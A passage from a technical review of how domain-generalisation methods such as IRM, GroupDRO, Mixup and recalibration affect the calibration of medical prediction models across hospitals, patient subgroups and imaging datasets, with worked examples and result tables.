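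The table shows the AUROC on held-out studies, and the Brier score and log loss on held-out countries before and after Platt scaling. Platt scaling refits the intercept and slope, here using only samples from the training countries. "Balanced" models give each training study equal weight.

| Model | AUROC, unseen study | Brier score, unseen country | Log loss, unseen country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net (a linear model) | 0.809 | 0.198 → 0.186 | 0.644 → 0.562 |
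| Balanced elastic net | 0.816 | 0.190 → 0.175 | 0.609 → 0.534 |
| LightGBM | 0.827 | 0.180 → 0.169 | 0.630 → 0.521 |
| Neural network, ERM | 0.806 | – | – |
| Balanced neural network, ERM | 0.811 | – | – |
| Neural network, CORAL | 0.812 | – | – |
| Neural network, GroupDRO | 0.806 | – | – |

CORAL improved on the plain ERM network by 0.006, only slightly more than balancing the studies did, and GroupDRO did not improve on the plain network. The article gives no calibration results for any of the neural networks, so its results cannot show whether CORAL or GroupDRO produces better probabilities than ERM.

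Recalibration clearly improved the conventional models' probabilities. LightGBM's original log loss of 0.630 was not much better than the 0.693 of a constant 50% prediction, and Platt scaling lowered it to 0.521 without using any labels from the test country. These figures are averages over countries, and scaling made the probabilities worse for some combinations of model and country.

The probabilities would also need correction before use in screening. Each study's researchers decided how many patients and healthy people to recruit, and the share with cancer ranged from 0% to 100% across studies and was 46% overall. In a population where 1% had cancer, a calibrated prediction of 50% from these data would correspond to a risk of about 1.2%, provided that patients and healthy people each looked the same as in the studies.

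### Why the findings differ

The number of sites is one possible reason for the mixed results. All three comparisons on hospital records used only three training environments, which may be too few to reveal the unstable relations. But CRC-TrustBench trained on up to 14 studies and still found almost no gain in ranking. More sites also help ERM. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that a collection as large as eICU contains at least one similar training hospital for almost every test hospital. Invariant training may therefore be useful only when there are enough hospitals for it to work but too few for ERM to perform well.

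The strength of the confounding also matters. In the experiments of Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, a copy of the outcome that was wrong 30% of the time lowered ERM's AUROC from 0.879 to 0.694, and IRM recovered only 0.010 of the loss under ordinary selection. The AUROC of Zhang and Li's supervised model fell much less, from 0.865 to 0.819, and their penalties recovered half of the loss. Zhang and Li's records may have contained more traces of local practice that a penalty could remove. Rockenschaub and colleagues used 52 harmonised features, mostly vital signs and laboratory values, and left out medication and procedures.

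Baseline tuning could also explain part of the gain. Both earlier benchmarks tried ten random combinations of settings for ERM. Zhang and Li matched the architectures but do not describe how they tuned the supervised model or chose γ and λ. If results from the held-out hospital influenced the choice of γ and λ, the comparison would favour the method that has these two extra settings.

The comparison also lacks a supervised model recalibrated on data from the training hospitals. Recalibration might remove the invariant model's 0.016 advantage in ECE. If it did, the case for the penalties would rest on ranking, because recalibration would leave the 0.023 advantage in AUROC almost unchanged.

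## Medical scans and patient subgroups

A model can be calibrated for a hospital's patients as a whole and still give some of them the wrong risks. If it overestimates the risk of younger patients and underestimates that of older ones, the errors may cancel out overall, but they will no longer cancel at a hospital with a different mix of ages. GroupDRO, which minimises the worst loss across groups, can address this if the groups are patient subgroups instead of hospitals. Its results on intensive care records were close to those of ERM, but its effect on the predicted probabilities can be much larger with patient subgroups.

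### How GroupDRO reweights groups

For K groups with average losses ℓ₁ to ℓ_K, GroupDRO solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lambda}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k\,\ell_k(\theta), \qquad \lambda_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_k\lambda_k=1 .$$

The inner maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. In practice, the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues changes the weights gradually. After each batch of cases it updates the weights and then adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the weighted loss:

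$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \frac{\lambda_k\,e^{\eta\ell_k}}{\sum_j \lambda_j\,e^{\eta\ell_j}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta-\gamma\,\nabla_\theta\sum_k\lambda_k\,\ell_k(\theta).$$

Here η and γ set the sizes of the two steps.

Suppose there are two equally large groups of patients. In the first, 10% have a disease, and in the second 30% do, but the groups can't be distinguished from their records. ERM predicts 20% for everyone, which gives a log loss of 0.362 in the first group and 0.639 in the second. With η = 1, one update raises the second group's weight from 0.50 to 0.57. The best prediction under the new weights is 0.43 × 10% + 0.57 × 30%, or 21.4%. The second group has the higher loss at any prediction below 50%, so its weight keeps growing until the model predicts 30% for everyone.

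The model's prediction of 30% is right for the second group and three times too high for the first. The second group's loss has fallen only slightly, to 0.611, while the first group's has risen to 0.441. Across all patients, the true rate is 20%, so the model's prediction is too high overall.

A model that can tell the groups apart could predict 10% for the first and 30% for the second, but the objective does not require this. Once the second group's prediction is 30%, any prediction for the first group between about 0.2% and 44% gives the same worst-case loss. The first group keeps some weight during training, which moves its prediction towards 10%, but this effect weakens as the weight shrinks.

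Defining the groups partly by the outcome has a stronger effect. If the two groups are the sick and the healthy, and the model has no useful features, predicting 50% for everyone minimises the worst-case loss, however rare the disease is.

### Age, sex and ethnicity in hospital records

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, measured calibration separately for patients of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups. Their largest dataset contained 212,140 patients admitted to Stanford's hospitals. For these patients, they predicted death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days and readmission within 30 days. They also predicted deaths among patients in two intensive care databases, MIMIC-III and eICU.

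When predicting deaths at Stanford, the ERM model had an absolute calibration error of 0.27 percentage points overall. The error was 0.63 points for patients aged 18 to 29, 0.68 for those aged 75 to 89 and 0.65 for Black patients. Only 0.69% of the youngest patients died, so the model's average error for them was almost as large as their average risk. These estimates are imprecise because the test set, a quarter of the patients, would contain only about 40 deaths among the youngest patients and about 40 among Black patients.

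Pfohl and colleagues compared this model with separate models for each subgroup, balanced sampling (training on equal numbers from each subgroup), choosing models by their performance on the worst subgroup, and five versions of GroupDRO. Few of the alternatives improved calibration for any subgroup. Balanced sampling lowered the error for Black patients by 0.35 points (95% interval 0.05 to 0.89), and separate models lowered it by about 0.3 points in each of the two youngest age groups. When predicting deaths at Stanford, GroupDRO improved calibration only for patients aged 75 to 89, whose error fell by 0.37 points (0.05 to 0.57). With so many comparisons, some intervals would exclude zero by chance.

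When the groups were age bands, GroupDRO worsened calibration, log loss and AUROC, particularly for younger patients. Deaths are most common among the oldest patients, which gives them the highest loss. The two-group example suggests that GroupDRO therefore gives them the most weight and fits younger patients less well.

One of the five versions corrects for this by subtracting from each group's loss the loss from predicting the group's base rate for every member. In the example, this version would predict 19.3% for everyone, close to ERM's 20%. It also did the least damage in the age experiment, while the version that raised the weight of groups with a low AUROC did the most. Choosing ERM models by their worst subgroup's AUROC raised the overall AUROC by about 0.007 but also increased the overall calibration error.

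On the other tasks, ERM was again best, with few exceptions. Some alternatives improved overall calibration when predicting long stays but did not lower the log loss, and none improved on ERM when predicting readmission. In both intensive care databases, Pfohl and colleagues found that ERM performed best overall and in every subgroup. The test patients came from the same sources as the training patients, so these results concern fairness between subgroups without a change of hospital.

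### Chest X-rays and rebalanced classes

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models on 12 datasets, four of them medical. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert are collections of chest X-rays from Boston and Stanford respectively, and models must recognise the X-rays with no abnormal finding. In MIMICNotes, models predict death from clinical notes. CXRMultisite combines the two X-ray collections so that 90% of the patients with pneumonia come from Boston and 90% of those without it come from Stanford.

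The groups combined an attribute, such as race and sex, with the outcome, so GroupDRO could give more weight to the rarer class. The table shows ECE in percentage points and AUROC, both averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Share of rarer class | ECE, ERM | ECE, IRM | ECE, GroupDRO | AUROC, ERM | AUROC, GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 40% | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 0.852 | 0.837 |
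| CheXpert | 10% | 8.6 | 4.4 | 21.1 | 0.848 | 0.860 |
| MIMICNotes | 10% | 2.1 | 1.9 | 22.2 | 0.853 | 0.850 |
| CXRMultisite | 1.7% | 0.3 | 47.3 | 29.3 | 0.931 | 0.794 |

GroupDRO has a higher ECE than ERM on all four. On CheXpert it ranks patients slightly better than ERM, so its higher ECE there comes mainly from the size of its scores. If its weights balanced the two classes completely, they would multiply the odds of the rarer class by nine and turn a correct prediction of 10% into 50%. Two methods that only rebalance the training data had similar ECEs on CheXpert, 20.1 and 20.9 points.

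The pattern extends to the non-medical datasets. On the five datasets with the most unequal classes, GroupDRO raised ECE by 29.0, 20.1, 12.5, 4.7 and 4.1 points, in order of imbalance. On the other seven, ECE changed by between −3.8 and +2.3 points.

GroupDRO improves worst-group accuracy on CheXpert, as it is designed to, from 50.2% to 74.5%. But this accuracy depends on which scores lie above 50%, and the similar AUROCs suggest that an ERM model with a lower threshold for the rarer class could achieve much of the gain. Refitting the intercept could correct GroupDRO's probabilities, but it would move many scores back across 50% and probably undo much of the improvement in worst-group accuracy.

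IRM's ECE on CheXpert is half of ERM's, but its worst-group accuracy is only 34.4%. Yang and colleagues chose the settings for these comparisons by worst-group accuracy on the test data. This favours ERM models that predict the rarer class more often and may have raised ERM's ECE.

CXRMultisite shows that a low ECE can mean little. The ERM model predicts "no pneumonia" for every patient, which is correct 98.3% of the time, and its confidence matches this rate. Its AUROC is 0.931, but a model that recognised only which hospital took the X-ray would reach 0.90. Such a model would give Boston patients a risk of 13% and Stanford patients a risk of 0.2%. Both figures are correct here because the test images are a random sample of the same combined data, but they would be useless at a third hospital. IRM and GroupDRO have lower AUROCs, perhaps because they rely less on the hospital, but their probabilities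 are badly wrong even on the combined data.

The other X-ray tests also use random splits, so the table measures calibration on hospitals seen in training. GroupDRO raises both worst-group accuracy and ECE on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Yang and colleagues describe the relation between the two measures as a trade-off with a negative correlation. These results fit "trade-off" better, because a lower ECE is better and a negative correlation would therefore mean that the two improve together.

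Choosing models by ECE would not protect the worst group either. Averaged over all 12 datasets, the model with the lowest validation ECE was 17.9 points less accurate in the worst group than the best available model. Choosing by accuracy in the worst class reduced this gap to 2.4 points without requiring labels for patients' sex or race.

### Fairness corrections and CT scans

A network can often infer a patient's demographic attributes from a scan and use them as a shortcut to the diagnosis. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) examines models trained not to do this, using X-ray datasets from around the world and other medical images. Removing the shortcuts narrowed performance gaps between demographic groups on data from the training sources and kept overall performance about the same, but the fairness gain did not transfer to data from elsewhere.

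Equal performance across groups is also a different goal from correct probabilities. For example, sex affects breast cancer risk, so a model that could not use it would tend to underestimate women's risk and overestimate men's. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* therefore recommends matching a model's reliance on such an attribute to the attribute's true causal effect. It also suggests that monitoring fairness at each hospital may be more valuable than a developer's guarantee.

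*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (Johnny, Guda and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty of strength α to GroupDRO to keep the group weights close to equal, which could in principle limit the damage to calibration. The worst-case weights under such a penalty are proportional to exp(ℓ_k/α), where ℓ_k is the loss on group k. In the two-group example, α = 0.5 would lower GroupDRO's prediction from 30% to 22.4%.

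They trained the method on chest CT scans from four centres to recognise COVID-19, and on a second collection with eight groups defined by sex and diagnosis. They report only the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity at a fixed decision rule and so does not measure calibration. For COVID-19, the best version of the method scored 0.835, compared with 0.804 for class-weighted cross-entropy and 0.827 for focal loss, which gives less weight to cases the model already gets right. They did not include ordinary ERM in the comparison.

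It is also unclear whether the penalty caused the gain. In the published formulas, α does not appear in the weight update and the penalty does not depend on the model's parameters, so changing α would not affect training. Yet the score falls from 0.824 at α = 0.1 to 0.726 at 0.3, then rises to 0.835 at 0.5. Unless the code differs from the formulas, random variation between runs could explain part of this, given that there are 308 validation scans. Johnny and colleagues attribute a low score at one centre to an unusual scanner or protocol, but the validation data from that centre contain no COVID-19 cases, which caps the centre's score at 0.5.

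### Losses, recalibration and ensembles for shifted images

Roschewitz and colleagues tried to improve calibration without changing how a model treats groups or environments. Four of their eight tests used medical images: mammograms from different scanners to assess breast density, photographs from different countries to detect diabetic eye disease, chest X-rays, and the Camelyon17 tumour slides. The other four used wildlife pictures or other natural images. They compared standard cross-entropy (ERM) with four losses designed to reduce overconfidence.

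One was label smoothing, and another was entropy regularisation, which rewards spread-out predictions. For C classes with targets y_k, the combination of the two minimises

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{C}\tilde y_k\log p_k \;-\; \beta H(p), \qquad \tilde y_k=(1-\varepsilon)\,y_k+\frac{\varepsilon}{C},$$

where H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k is the entropy of the prediction, ε = 0.05 and β = 0.1. The remaining loss was focal loss.

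Without recalibration, the combined loss had the lowest ECE under shift in seven of the eight tests and the lowest Brier score in six. On two natural-image datasets, Living17 and Entity30, its ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Neither of its components was as consistent when used alone.

The formula also shows how the combined loss can worsen calibration on the original data. Suppose a two-class model is right on 99% of a group of images. Cross-entropy is lowest at a confidence of 99%, but the combined loss is lowest at 95.2%. The model is then 3.8 points underconfident on the original data, though the lower confidence helps calibration when accuracy falls on new data. In several of the eight tests, the losses and calibrators with the lowest ECE under shift had a higher ECE on the original data.

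Recalibration removed the advantage of the special losses, and none of them then consistently beat cross-entropy. Roschewitz and colleagues tried temperature scaling, isotonic regression, a combination of the two, and a method that sets a temperature for each image from the overall size of the network's outputs. The choice of method mattered less than the data used to fit it. Adding unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration data gave the best calibration under shift in all eight tests. About one texture photograph for every ten ordinary calibration images worked well. With this addition, even plain temperature scaling performed at least as well as the more elaborate method designed for shifts.

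The textures belong to none of the model's classes, so they probably push the calibrator towards lower confidence on unfamiliar images. They are easy to obtain because they need not come from the new hospital or even show anything medical. But using them sometimes raised the calibration error on familiar images considerably. Another method adjusts the temperature according to how far an image is from the training images in the network's feature space. It helped on mammograms, made some calibrators worse on Camelyon17 and changed little in several other tests.

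Pretraining improved calibration on both familiar and shifted images, regardless of the loss or calibrator used afterwards. Roschewitz and colleagues found that networks pretrained on very large image collections and then fine-tuned were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, even when the latter had a strong post-hoc calibrator. In an additional test, they traced the improvement to the pretraining rather than the networks' larger size. Recalibration improved the pretrained networks further, so the two benefits are partly additive.

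Ensembles of three networks also had lower errors under shift than their individual members. Temperature scaling worked better under shift when the researchers applied it to each network before averaging. If three calibrated networks give an unfamiliar image probabilities of 90%, 90% and 30% for the same class, their average is 70%, so disagreement lowers the ensemble's confidence. Averaging can also make the ensemble underconfident on familiar images. Scaling afterwards corrects this by making predictions more extreme, but it also does so on unfamiliar images. However, scaling after averaging gave better calibration on the original data in five of the eight tests. Adding textures to the calibration data helped single networks but often harmed ensembles.

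### Medical vision-language models

Pretraining does not guarantee well-calibrated probabilities either. Sharifdeen and colleagues tested eight networks pretrained on images paired with text, four general and four medical. They adapted most of the networks to a new task by prompt tuning, which learns a few numbers that replace the words of a text prompt and leaves the network unchanged. They used 16 labelled examples per class and ran each experiment with three random seeds.

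The medical networks generally had a lower ECE than the general-purpose ones. MedCLIP was an exception on chest X-rays, where it was poorly calibrated. BioMedCLIP, trained on a much broader collection of biomedical images and text, was better calibrated. ECE also varied with the prompt-tuning method. On four collections of retinal photographs, three methods had an average ECE of about 3.5 to 4.8 points. A fourth had an ECE of 11.5 points and an accuracy of about 72%, and a fifth had about 23 points and 66%.

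For each network, the researchers ranked seven calibration methods on the original data and again on shifted data, and the two rankings agreed poorly. For retinal photographs, they used the Messidor collection for the first ranking and three other collections for the second. They measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, which is the share of the 21 pairs of methods that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On retinal photographs, the correlation was negative or close to zero for most networks. Over all 30 comparisons, which also covered X-rays and tissue slides, the median was −0.048, which corresponds to 10 pairs in the same order and 11 in opposite orders.

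A single comparison of seven methods is imprecise. Depending on the test, 17 or 18 of the 21 pairs of methods would have to agree for a significant result, so a non-significant result in any one comparison is weak evidence against agreement. The average over all 30 comparisons is more informative, although many of them share the same original ranking and so are not independent.

Prompt tuning with no calibration method most often had the lowest ECE on the original data. Under shift, the typical ECE rose for most methods. Two methods that draw on the pretrained network's knowledge saw it fall for some networks, but they had been among the less consistent methods on the original data. No method was reliable on both the original and the shifted data.

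### Comparing the sizes of the gains

Three of the non-medical datasets in *Change is Hard* allow a direct comparison because their test sets contain kinds of image missing from the training data. NICO++ tests on combinations of object and setting that are absent or rare in training, ImageNetBG swaps the backgrounds of photographs, and Living17 tests on unseen subtypes of known classes. The table gives ECE in percentage points. MMD is a distribution-matching method, Mixup trains on blends of two images, and last-layer retraining refits only the final layer of an ERM network on held-out, group-balanced data.

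| Training method | NICO++ | ImageNetBG | Living17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.4 | 5.8 | 53.5 |
| IRM | 7.0 | 5.2 | 53.5 |
| MMD | 9.2 | 5.8 | 48.4 |
| GroupDRO | 8.7 | 4.3 | 55.8 |
| Mixup | 2.5 | 3.3 | 34.6 |
| Last-layer retraining | 19.4 | 9.9 | 3.4 |

Mixup reduces ECE relative to ERM by more than IRM, MMD or GroupDRO does on all three datasets. IRM's largest reduction is 3.4 points, on NICO++, where Mixup's is 7.9. Mixup also keeps accuracy within two points of ERM's and does not require group labels.

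The comparison is less fair to the invariant methods on ImageNetBG and Living17, which have no attribute labels. IRM's results on Living17 are identical to ERM's on every measure, so IRM probably had no environments to compare, and GroupDRO could only reweight the classes.

On Living17, ERM is right 28% of the time and far too confident. Retraining the last layer almost eliminates the calibration error and barely changes accuracy, which suggests that most of the calibration error came from the last layer, which turns features into probabilities. But the same method nearly doubles ERM's ECE on NICO++ and raises it by about 70% on ImageNetBG. On CheXpert it raises ECE from 8.6 points to 39.5, a larger increase than GroupDRO causes.

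Mixup's advantage did not extend to the medical datasets. Its ECE was within 0.2 points of ERM's on three of them. On CheXpert it was higher than ERM's, at 16.1 points, and varied widely between runs. The test patients in these datasets came from the training hospitals, so the best evidence on medical images from new sites is still the work of Roschewitz and colleagues. In their experiments, pretraining, ensembling and recalibration all improved ERM's probabilities. The experiments did not include IRM, distribution matching or GroupDRO, so they do not show whether any of those objectives would further improve a pretrained, recalibrated ensemble.
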